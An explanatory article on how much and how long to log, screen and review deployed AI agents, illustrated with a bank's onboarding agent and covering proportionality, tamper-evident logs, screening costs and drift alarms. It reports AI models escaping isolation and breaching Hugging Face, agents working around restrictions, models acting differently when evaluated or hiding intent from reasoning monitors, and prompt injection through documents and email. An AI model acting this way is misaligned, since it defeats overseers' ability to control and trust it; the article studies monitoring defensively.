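# How much to monitor deployed AI agents, and for how long: targeted checks and continuous monitoring compared

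## What it means to monitor a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, code, databases or websites. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal and chooses each step based on the results so far, until it finishes or hands the task to a person. Monitoring a deployed agent means observing what it does once people rely on it for real work, so that someone can notice mistakes, misuse or attacks and intervene. The provider, which develops and supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work, usually both have a part in monitoring.

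The question of how much to monitor agents has become more pressing as they have gained the power to change things. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or execute financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Their main example is a bank's agent for taking on new clients, which verifies identities, pulls credit histories and flags compliance risks.

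Real banks are close to this. Goldman Sachs plans to use Anthropic's Claude model for client onboarding, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, said in the article that rule-based software already handles most cases and that the agent is for the exceptions. For example, an applicant's driving licence may be about to expire, or the applicant and a spouse may both own part of a company, in which case the bank must check the spouse too. Argenti described many such small decisions, which the agent makes by reasoning when no rule covers the case.

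### What one run leaves behind

Suppose a woman who owns half of a small company applies to a bank for a business account. The bank's AI agent reads its instructions, her passport scan and the company's registration. It queries a credit database, finds that her husband owns the other half, opens a second check on him, writes a note on the risk and passes the file to a compliance officer. The trace is the full record of that run: instructions, visible reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs.

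There is no agreed format for a trace. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a minimum:

- identifiers for the session, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in force
- a summary of the agent's plan and the tools it selected
- every tool call with its arguments, permission checks, outputs and errors
- the results of safety checks, and any alerts, human approvals or takeovers

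*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to record the plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. With these additional records, an investigator at the bank could see that the agent considered asking the husband for another document and decided against it. The bank would also be storing more of the agent's speculation about him, which is of doubtful value as evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise their agents, calls reasoning traces "inherently unreliable" for monitoring. Tool calls are better evidence because they at least show what the agent did.

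The data in this one trace concern several people, and only some of them chose to deal with the agent. The user is the bank clerk who started the run. Other employees also appear, especially the compliance officer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, calls for logs of critical actions to include the approver's identity and the time. The customer is the applicant. Her husband is a third party, who may not know that an AI system has examined his finances. An analyst interviewed by American Banker added counterparties, the firms on the other side of a client's trades, and advised banks to find out what data the AI vendor retains.

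### Why testing before release does not suffice

The bank should run its agent on a thousand old applications before giving it a new one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for continuing to monitor the agent after that. The study, numbered NIST AI 800-4, was published in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gives several reasons why laboratory results do not carry over to real use. Tests take place in controlled settings that leave out most of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions, so two identical applications may be treated differently. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not. The system also changes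 after release, as vendors ship updates and features that nobody tested in the bank's setting.

An alternative is to restrict what the agent can do and watch it less. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted, which restrictions can't be designed to prevent. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email instructing the agent to pass on a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking anything. Their reply seems right, but restrictions can still reduce how much monitoring has to catch. A bank that doesn't let its agent open accounts prevents a whole class of harm without anyone reading an applicant's file, though the agent could still write an unfair risk note without exceeding its permissions.

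The NIST study draws on a literature review and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of the NIST AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, though the study gives a total of over 250. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The study is a good guide to what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it does not measure how often agents fail or how well any monitoring method detects those failures.

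From this material Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring, which translate easily to the bank:

| Category | What it covers | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the agent still read passports correctly after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | How often do credit queries time out? |
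| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do compliance officers understand the risk notes, or just approve them? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Has a forged document carried hidden instructions? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal rules | Did the agent check every co-owner? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Does one group of applicants meet more refusals than others? |

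These categories call for very different records. A bank can count time-outs without any personal data, but to find instructions inside a forged document, it may need the document itself. The statement that a bank "monitors its agent" therefore doesn't specify what it needs to record.

The study reports many obstacles to monitoring, several of which affect how much to record and for how long. Participants said they had no trusted standards to monitor against, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do once an anomaly appeared. Logs are scattered across distributed systems. At the bank, the model provider, the credit agency and the bank itself may each hold parts of the log for one run. Correct answers to compare with the agent's outputs are often late, expensive or missing. Participants also repeatedly mentioned cost, especially for long agent tasks, and a shortage of qualified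 staff. The study also describes a security risk that systems may behave well only while they detect monitoring.

Two of the obstacles conflict. Gradual decline in performance, or "drift", may show only over a longer observation window (the stretch of past activity that a detection system can examine together), which requires more records. But participants also worried that monitoring may infringe privacy. Removing names doesn't settle this, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider work out who the user was. The study leaves open how to balance these concerns, how often to monitor (one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"), and whether the level of risk should determine how much to monitor.

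### Four acts under one word

Part of the difficulty lies in the word. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. That suits a survey of the field. For someone deciding what happens to an applicant's passport scan it is too wide, because it runs together four acts:

- *Recording* captures what happens in a run.
- *Automated screening* is examination by software, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another AI model. The software may flag a run, that is, mark it as needing review.
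- *Human reading* begins when a person opens the trace.
- *Keeping* is storage after the run has ended, until deletion. Its length is the retention period.

Each act has its own scope (which runs and which data) and duration. The bank might record tool calls for all applicants but the agent's reasoning only for business accounts. It might screen every run as it happens but have a compliance officer read only the flagged runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes two forms of human reading. Developers either watch logs and reasoning in real time, ready to pause the agent, or review its outputs afterwards. Watching in real time can prevent harm, but it occupies a person for as long as the agent works.

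Because these acts are separable, a system can screen everything without keeping a record. The bank's software could check each tool call in working memory, block the dangerous ones and discard the content. This could stop an agent from sending a client's file to a stranger, but the bank would have no record to consult six months later when a rejected applicant asks what happened. Alternatively, the bank could archive every trace and read almost none of them until someone complains. It could then answer the applicant, but it would not have stopped the leak. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the EU's AI Act also treats logging and human oversight as separate duties.

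The European Court of Human Rights (2021) drew similar lines in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, a case about intelligence services that intercepted communications in bulk. The Court divided the process into interception and initial retention, automated selection, examination by analysts, and later retention and use. It held that the right to respect for private life applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process advances, rejecting the British government's argument that the only meaningful interference with privacy occurred when the services selected communications for examination. Under the ruling, intercepting communications and immediately discarding them is not a particularly significant interference, but merely storing them interferes with privacy even if the data are in coded form. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the content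 or information about a particular person. The ruling departed from the earlier Chamber judgment in the same case, which, as the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) observes, had treated access to the data as a separate and further interference.

The comparison is limited because the case concerned secret state surveillance, mostly of people of no interest to the state, whereas the bank's applicants hand over their documents to get an account. The ordering of intrusions is still useful because it gives a reason to count storing records as a drawback even when nobody reads them.

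### Blanket logging, continuous monitoring and targeted checks

The four acts can be used to define the main approaches without overlap. Blanket logging records and keeps the activity of every run, whether or not anything looks wrong. Continuous monitoring automatically examines all activity as it happens or soon after, with or without keeping the records. A targeted check examines certain runs, users or functions more closely, starting for a stated reason and ending at a stated time.

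| | Recording | Automated screening | Human reading | Keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket logging | Every run | Optional | Optional | Every run, for a set period or without limit |
| Continuous monitoring | Every run, if only for the moment of examination | Every run | Optional, often flagged runs only | Optional |
| Targeted check | Chosen runs, often in more detail | Chosen runs, more thoroughly | Chosen runs | What the check needs, for as long as it needs it |

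In practice, targeted checks are less separate from the other two than people often suggest. A targeted check needs a trigger, the observed signal that starts it. The trigger can be a complaint from an applicant, in which case the bank need not have screened anyone. But if it is an alarm from a classifier, the classifier must already have been examining every run, which is continuous monitoring. A check of past activity can also find only what somebody recorded and kept.

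Srikumar and Nguyen favour a mixture of this kind. They want companies to log useful detail without recording every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than an agent that summarises meetings. They cite Anthropic as an example to follow for screening, because it runs a light check on all traffic to its models and reserves more intensive analysis for the small share that the check flags. The number of harmful runs such a mixture catches depends on how rare they are and how good the first check is.

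### The proportionality test

Choosing among these arrangements means weighing a gain in safety against a burden on people. Courts can make such comparisons with the proportionality test, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces to the 1986 Canadian judgment *R v Oakes*. Each of the test's four questions can be applied to a plan to log everything the bank's agent does.

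1. Is the aim important enough? Preventing fraud, data leaks and wrongful refusals surely is. Using the same traces to time the clerks is a different aim and needs its own justification.
2. Does the measure serve the aim? Full traces help to explain a wrongful refusal, but an archive that nobody screens will not stop a leak in progress.
3. Would something less intrusive do? The bank might log that the agent checked a passport without storing the image, or delete unflagged traces early.
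4. Is the gain worth the burden? The burden falls on every applicant, and on the husband who never applied.

Much depends on the third question. In Lord Reed's version, given in the UK Supreme Court, a milder measure counts only if it does not unacceptably compromise the aim. A bank may therefore reject early deletion if complaints usually arrive after the records are gone, but not merely because long storage is more convenient.

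The case in which Lord Reed set this out, the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), is also a warning about targeted checks. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The majority found this disproportionate because comparable banks posed the same risk and nothing justified singling out one of them. By the same reasoning, closer scrutiny of applicants from one country needs a reason that distinguishes them from other applicants. Judges can still disagree when they apply the test, as they did in this case, where the court split five to four and Lord Reed dissented.

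The European Court of Human Rights required bulk interception to be assessed for necessity and proportionality at each stage. The bank can likewise apply the four questions separately to recording, screening, reading and keeping. Screening every application for hidden instructions may well pass, while keeping an unlimited archive of the agent's reasoning about the same applicants fails the third question.

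## Recording and screening everything an agent does

If the bank records and screens every run of its onboarding agent, it has to choose what to capture, join records from several systems, protect them against alteration and use software to examine them. A weakness in any of the first three steps limits what the software can find.

### What goes into the log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which concerns tests rather than live use, divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including its instructions and its list of tools. Execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results, which may run to a handful of steps or thousands. For the woman who applied for a business account, the log might contain the following:

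| Field | Record from her application | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The clerk who started the run, the agent's own account, her file number | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tool settings in force that day | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? |
| Prompts | The bank's standing instructions and the clerk's request | Did anyone ask for this? |
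| Reasoning | The text in which the agent decides to check her husband | Why did the agent apparently take this step? |
| Tool calls | The credit query, with its search terms, result and any error | What did the agent do? |
| Data touched | Her passport scan, the company registration, her husband's credit file | Whose information did the agent use? |
| Outputs | The risk note | What did the compliance officer receive? |
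| Human interventions | The officer's approval, correction or refusal, with the time | Who could have stopped a mistake? |

The clerk's request is only a small part of what the model receives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need the model's complete inputs, which at the bank would include the text of every uploaded document. The paper also recommends separate logs for each component around the model, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's output. If the risk note describes the wrong man, these logs would show whether the model confused two people or a small program cut off half a surname before sending the credit query.

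The record of a tool call also needs more than the tool's name. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe each call by seven items: the chain of people and systems whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the session and time, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. They want this detail because the person who requested the task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the password may all be different. The agent's account may have valid access to the credit database even though the clerk never asked for a check on the husband. An entry reading "credit query, successful" would hide that. The evidence of origin can distinguish a query that followed the bank's instructions from one that followed a sentence in an applicant's document.

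### Joining the records into one trace

The usual way to join the logs of the bank, the model provider and the credit agency is to give the run a random identifier and attach it to every request that leaves the agent. Each step also gets its own number and is logged with the number of the step that caused it, so software can rebuild the run as a tree even if two sub-agents worked at the same time. Matching records by timestamp works poorly because clocks differ between systems and two clerks may query the same agency in the same second.

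The separate logs are worth joining because they contain different information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early argument for activity logs, suggests that a deployer's logs are more useful for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and a tool provider's logs for understanding the effects of the tool itself. The bank's log might show a poor credit score followed by a cautious risk note. The query might have matched another man with the same name, and that error might appear only in the credit agency's log. The paper adds that logs from different agents may need joining when one agent continues another's work, for example when an onboarding agent passes a client to an agent that does annual reviews.

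### Protecting the log against alteration

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or an employee with something to hide, can rewrite it. The simplest protection is to separate control of the log from control of the agent. The software that runs the agent's tools should write the log, the agent's own account should have no access to it, and the log's storage should accept new entries but no changes to existing ones. The people who administer the agent should not also administer that storage.

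A hash chain makes any remaining tampering visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing a single character gives a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. For each new record *r*ₙ, the system computes a code from the record and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone later edits record 12, the credit query, the code for record 12 no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An insider who controls the whole store could recompute all of them, so the bank should regularly give the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, whose copy would expose the change. Records added since the last time this was done could still be altered undetected.

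The chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or reveal a step that nobody logged. It also makes deletion harder, because erasing the passport scan breaks the chain if the scan is part of a record. The bank can avoid this by storing the scan elsewhere and putting only a hash in the record, computed from the scan and a secret random value so that nobody can recover the contents by guessing. It can later delete the scan and the secret value, and the rest of the log will still pass verification.

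### How a model examines a trace

Companies use a second AI model to screen what agents do because people can't keep up. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave the example of a person trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. The screening model receives a description of the behaviour to look for, along with the trace or its latest part, and returns a judgement.

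Long runs are harder to record and screen because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that nears this limit replaces the earlier text with a summary, which may omit important details, so the log should keep the original text too. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a second model to review internal use of its coding agent, Codex. The reviewing model examined the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarised its earlier work.

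If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent goes through the earlier transcripts, reconstructs the order of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. This comparison would suit the bank well, because if the agent writes in the risk note that it checked the husband's finances, the bank can check the credit agency's log to see whether any query arrived.

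### The case for covering every run

People can only write triggers for failures they have imagined, but a record of every run can help them find others. Suppose that after an update the bank's agent begins to treat some double surnames as two different people and reports that the applicants' papers are inconsistent. Each risk note looks reasonable, and the applicants can't see the pattern because they don't know one another. If the bank has recorded every run, an analyst who suspects a problem can search for all similar cases, including earlier ones. *Visibility into AI Agents* makes the related point that analysing logs can uncover new kinds of behaviour, which real-time monitoring can then look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise assigns known risks to fixed tests and uses monitoring to understand behaviour during training and deployment.

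Such discoveries depend on somebody thinking of the search, or on a screening model that notices an oddity its instructions don't describe.

The need to reconstruct what an agent did is a stronger argument for recording everything, because it doesn't depend on clever screening. Running the agent again can't replace a missing record, since it may behave differently and the bank may no longer have the same model version. The bank must therefore decide what to record before it knows which runs will matter. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that investigators also need organisational records, including design changes after release, documented safeguards and the routes for approval and escalation.

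An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports this argument. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors of agent reasoning did not run on those evaluations. Investigators could still review the agents' reasoning and actions because transcripts existed, and they traced the earliest related activity to 12 May. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed transcripts for its own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious.

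The same incident also shows that a record is of little use if nobody acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance. Clear rules for passing on warnings might have helped in this case, but more logging would not have.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

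By then, OpenAI had published the most detailed figures on screening nearly everything a group of agents does. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's account from March. The agents were a sensitive case because they could access selected company systems, inspect the code behind safeguards and sometimes try to change it. The monitor, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. It examined each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

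OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. Less than 0.1% of traffic was not monitored, mostly in custom-built or local setups. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert in 20,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate for ordinary work was lower. Most of the other alerts involved agents that were too willing to work around restrictions in order to finish a task. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agents had motives beyond the task, and it changed its instructions and safeguards in response to the findings.

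These figures count what the monitor flagged, which may be very different from what the agents did. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor missed in real traffic. The uncovered tenth of a percent also matters, because it amounts to 20,000 of the 20 million runs, many more than the number of moderate alerts, and because unusual setups may well carry unusual risks.

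The best evidence on how many incidents the monitor misses comes from comparing its flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and it found further incidents that nobody had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If the reports were a random sample of all incidents and the monitor caught all *n* of them, a rough upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, would be 3/*n*. With 30 reports, the monitor could still be missing up to one incident in ten, and with 300, up to one in a hundred. Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison can't cover misconduct that is hard for both people and software to detect.

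Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which automated monitors did less well. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The incidents and systems differ from OpenAI's, so the figure doesn't contradict the March results, but it gives the bank a good reason to keep a complaints line open however much it screens.

The July incident exposed a different weakness in the March figure. The 99.9% referred only to internal coding work, but the incident began in evaluations. A company can thus report almost complete coverage while some of its riskiest work runs unmonitored. In August, OpenAI described its earlier coverage of internal coding agents as "a significant majority", a weaker claim than 99.9%, and did not explain the difference.

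OpenAI then set a wider goal in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It aims to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, by late October the system covered all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every evaluation, reinforcement learning run and environment with tools. In November, OpenAI claimed coverage of all internal deployments that use tools, and of most other internal and external settings, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

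OpenAI has reported two results from the expanded system. When it replayed the July incident, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped isolation, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to improve how well its monitoring detected this type of behaviour, so the replay probably tested the system on a case that had helped to shape it. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A live case from September is more persuasive. NDTV Profit reports that a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

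One live detection still isn't enough to establish a miss rate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists methods that could help estimate one, including simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Outsiders can't yet check the results, so the evidence for near-total screening comes largely from one company's account of its own system.

The speed of review also limits what the bank could expect. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A review within 30 minutes of the end of a run might have shortened the exposure, but preventing it would require a check before the agent acts.

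### What full coverage would cost the bank

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing complete logs would be impractically expensive for a bank. A rough calculation suggests that keeping the logs would cost less than processing them.

Suppose the agent handles a million applications a year, or 4,000 on each of 250 working days. Each run begins with 10,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and takes 40 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. The finished trace is 50,000 tokens long, about 200 kilobytes. The agent processes all the text so far at every step, so its inputs total about 1.2 million tokens per run. A system that saves the complete input at every step therefore stores about 24 times as much text as one that saves each passage once and refers back to it. Scanned documents add 5 megabytes per applicant. The prices below are round-number assumptions,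 not suppliers' quotations.

| Activity | Amount per year | Assumed price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store each passage once, plus scans | 5.2 terabytes | $300 per terabyte | about $1,600 |
| Store the complete input at every step, plus scans | 9.8 terabytes | $300 per terabyte | about $2,900 |
| A model examines each finished run once | 50 billion tokens | $1 per million tokens | $50,000 |
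| A model examines the whole run again after every step | 1.2 trillion tokens | $1 per million tokens | $1.2 million |
| A person reads 1% of runs, 15 minutes each | 2,500 hours | $60 per hour | $150,000 |
| A person reads every run, 15 minutes each | 250,000 hours | $60 per hour | $15 million |

The storage rows leave out backups, search software, security and the engineering work to join the logs. Even if these made storage a hundred times more expensive, it would cost about as much as having people read one run in a hundred. The cost of screening depends mainly on how often the software rereads the same text. Screening a run once at the end uses about 4% as many input tokens as the agent itself, while screening after every step uses about as many as the agent. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in cost.

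Reported screening costs vary just as widely. Srikumar and Nguyen write that Anthropic's real-time classifiers at first added 23% to computing costs, and that switching to a light first check cut this to about 1%. Deep investigation remains expensive. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in AI model credits investigating the July incident, eight times the bank's assumed yearly bill for examining every finished run once.

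### Scattered logs and concentrated data

Spending more on monitoring doesn't give a company access to records that another company holds. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team had already begun its own forensic reconstruction, so two companies held evidence about the same incident. The bank would face the same difficulty if its credit agency refused to share logs or had already deleted them. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common log format that covers the model called, the tools used and the data accessed, with privacy protections designed in from the start. This would make the logs easier to combine, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to share them.

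Storing everything in one trace creates a security risk, because a stolen archive would expose far more than a breach of any single system. The trace combines passport scans, credit files and the agent's speculation about applicants, which might otherwise be kept in separate systems with separate access rules. It may also contain a password that a tool returned by mistake.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions if a case merits it. The bank could do something similar every day by removing passwords before they enter the log and replacing passport numbers with codes in the copy that most staff use. It can't redact everything before screening, because searching for hidden instructions requires the text of the documents.

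### What reasoning text may leave out

The agent's reasoning is one of the most intrusive parts of the trace, and its value is the hardest to judge. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes it as especially important because an agent's intent often appears there before it acts. But this works only if the agent writes its intent down. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

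Some evidence from March 2026 was reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to control their reasoning, for instance by avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, although results for other models ranged up to 36.1%. A model that can't control its reasoning on request will presumably struggle to disguise it. However, the tests did not measure whether the reasoning included everything that had influenced the model, and a model can leave something out without disguising the rest.

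Later models may also be harder to monitor. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder for reviewers to monitor and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The essay argues that OpenAI plays down how much harder it is.

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for undesirable thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. According to NDTV Profit, this is why OpenAI now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags its reasoning.

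The bank should therefore look closer at a run when the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but shouldn't clear a run just because the reasoning looks innocent. It can confirm from the credit agency's log that the agent checked the husband's file. If the agent ignored one of his documents and never wrote down why, the bank won't find out by storing more of the agent's reasoning.

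## Checks triggered by a signal, and random samples

Suspicious reasoning is one signal that could lead the bank to examine a run closely. Several others come from outside the trace, and the bank can act on some of them without screening anything.

| Trigger | Example at the bank | What the bank needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | Software marks a passport scan that seems to contain hidden instructions | Automated screening of every run |
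| Complaint | A rejected applicant writes that the risk note describes someone else | A complaints line and the trace of that run |
| Incident report | The model provider warns that another customer's agent leaked files | A list of its own agents, with their versions and tools |
| Unusual credential use | The agent's account sends 300 credit queries in an hour | An access log, without any document contents |
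| Drift in error rates | Compliance officers correct more risk notes than usual | A daily count of corrections |
| Model update | The provider replaces the model behind the agent | Notice of the change and a set of old cases to rerun |

Complaints take little effort to collect, but people can't complain about something they don't know happened. The applicant's husband, for example, never heard of the credit query. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also stay quiet when reporting is too much trouble or they don't know that they can report. The bank can spot unusual credential use without opening anyone's documents. It also checks after a model update, even if nothing has gone wrong, because its earlier evidence about the agent may no longer apply.

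Some flags come from fixed rules. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built software that checks every tool call against four rules from the EU's data protection law, and tested it on four cases, including a bank's identity checks. One rule limits each call to the data its purpose requires. If the agent added an applicant's health records to a credit query, the software could remove them or block the call before it ran. The rules also take earlier events into account. If an applicant writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, her claim doesn't count unless the bank's own consent register has an entry for it.

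### Setting limits on a check

Once a signal appears, the bank has to decide how far its staff may look. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would start a review, and the literature that Rao and colleagues surveyed leaves open when to stop re-evaluating a model. A bounded check settles these matters in writing before anyone opens a trace. Suppose that officers correct more risk notes after an update on 2 March, and that several of the corrections concern applicants with double surnames. The order for the check could read as follows:

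- **Reason:** corrections have risen since the update, and early examples suggest that the agent treats double surnames as two people.
- **Runs and data:** applications from people with double surnames since 2 March. Reviewers may read tool calls and risk notes, and may open a passport scan only where the spelling of a name is in dispute.
- **Start and end:** 10 March to 24 March.
- **Test for closing:** the bank has found and repaired the cause, and 300 randomly chosen runs since the repair, all from applicants with double surnames, contain no such error.
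- **Renewal:** the head of compliance, who takes no part in the review, may extend the check once by two weeks and must give a written reason.

The test for closing a check matters most, because a reviewer who can decide later how much is enough can always find a reason to continue. Finding no errors in 300 random runs puts the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the bank considers 1% too high, it should say so at the start and plan to read more runs.

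The order also needs a rule for unexpected findings. A reviewer looking for surname errors may notice that a clerk has been running checks on a neighbour. Investigating that should require a new check with its own reason, since otherwise any check could grow into a general search. In an emergency, such as a suspected leak, the bank should stop the agent first and write the order within hours. The law may separately require suspicion of a particular person before anyone looks.

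### Alarms for gradual change

A wrong name in one risk note may stand out, but a small rise in errors across thousands of notes doesn't. The usual tool for detecting such a rise is the running sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let *x*ₜ be the number of corrections on day *t*, and μ the normal daily average. Each day the bank computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *K*)

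and sounds an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *H*. The allowance *K* absorbs ordinary variation, so on a normal day the sum tends to shrink. It can't fall below zero, which prevents a long good period from hiding a later decline. After a lasting rise in errors, the small excesses add up.

Suppose officers normally correct 2% of 4,000 notes a day, or 80, with a standard deviation of about 9. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance for detecting a rise of a given size is half that size. A bank that wants to detect a rise of 9 corrections a day therefore sets the allowance, *K*, at 4.5. In this example, it sets *H* at 36, or four standard deviations.

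| Day | Corrections | Excess over 84.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 91 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 March | 86 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 March | 95 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 March | 88 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
| 6 March | 93 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| 9 March | 91 | 6.5 | 37.0 (alarm) |

No single day stands out. Even the 95 corrections on 4 March are less than two standard deviations above normal, so a manager looking at daily totals would probably have done nothing.

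The threshold sets the trade between delay and false alarms. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a help page for statistical software, notes that a threshold of four standard deviations detects a small shift sooner than one of five but gives more false alarms. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, which SAS, another software company, defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long while all is well and short after a change. A standard approximation gives these values for the bank, if days are independent and the counts roughly follow a normal distribution:

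| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise of 9 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (four standard deviations) | about 340 working days | about 8 days |
| 45 (five standard deviations) | about 940 working days | about 10 days |

Raising the threshold thus adds two days of delay but removes almost two thirds of the false alarms. This favourable trade-off is typical of the method, because the delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) argues that the same limit on delay holds for a version that adjusts its own threshold. But the bank may want separate alarms for different countries, document types and kinds of surname. With 50 independent alarms at the lower threshold, there would be a false alarm about every seven working days.

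Evidence takes time to accumulate, which also limits how fast any detector can be at a given false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) derives a minimum average delay, at a 1% false-alarm rate, of about 1.3 tokens for detecting that a model has begun to make something up. Its best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on average, compared with 31 for a simpler method. These averages count only the cases that the detectors caught.

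Tests of drift alarms on language models have given mixed results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes an encouraging design that fits CUSUM alarms only to an agent's healthy runs, which would suit a bank with plenty of normal runs and few confirmed failures. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which deals with scarce human labels, gave a model increasingly difficult questions from step 200. The model's error risk passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, even though the test accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. The comparison method took some 30 steps longer.

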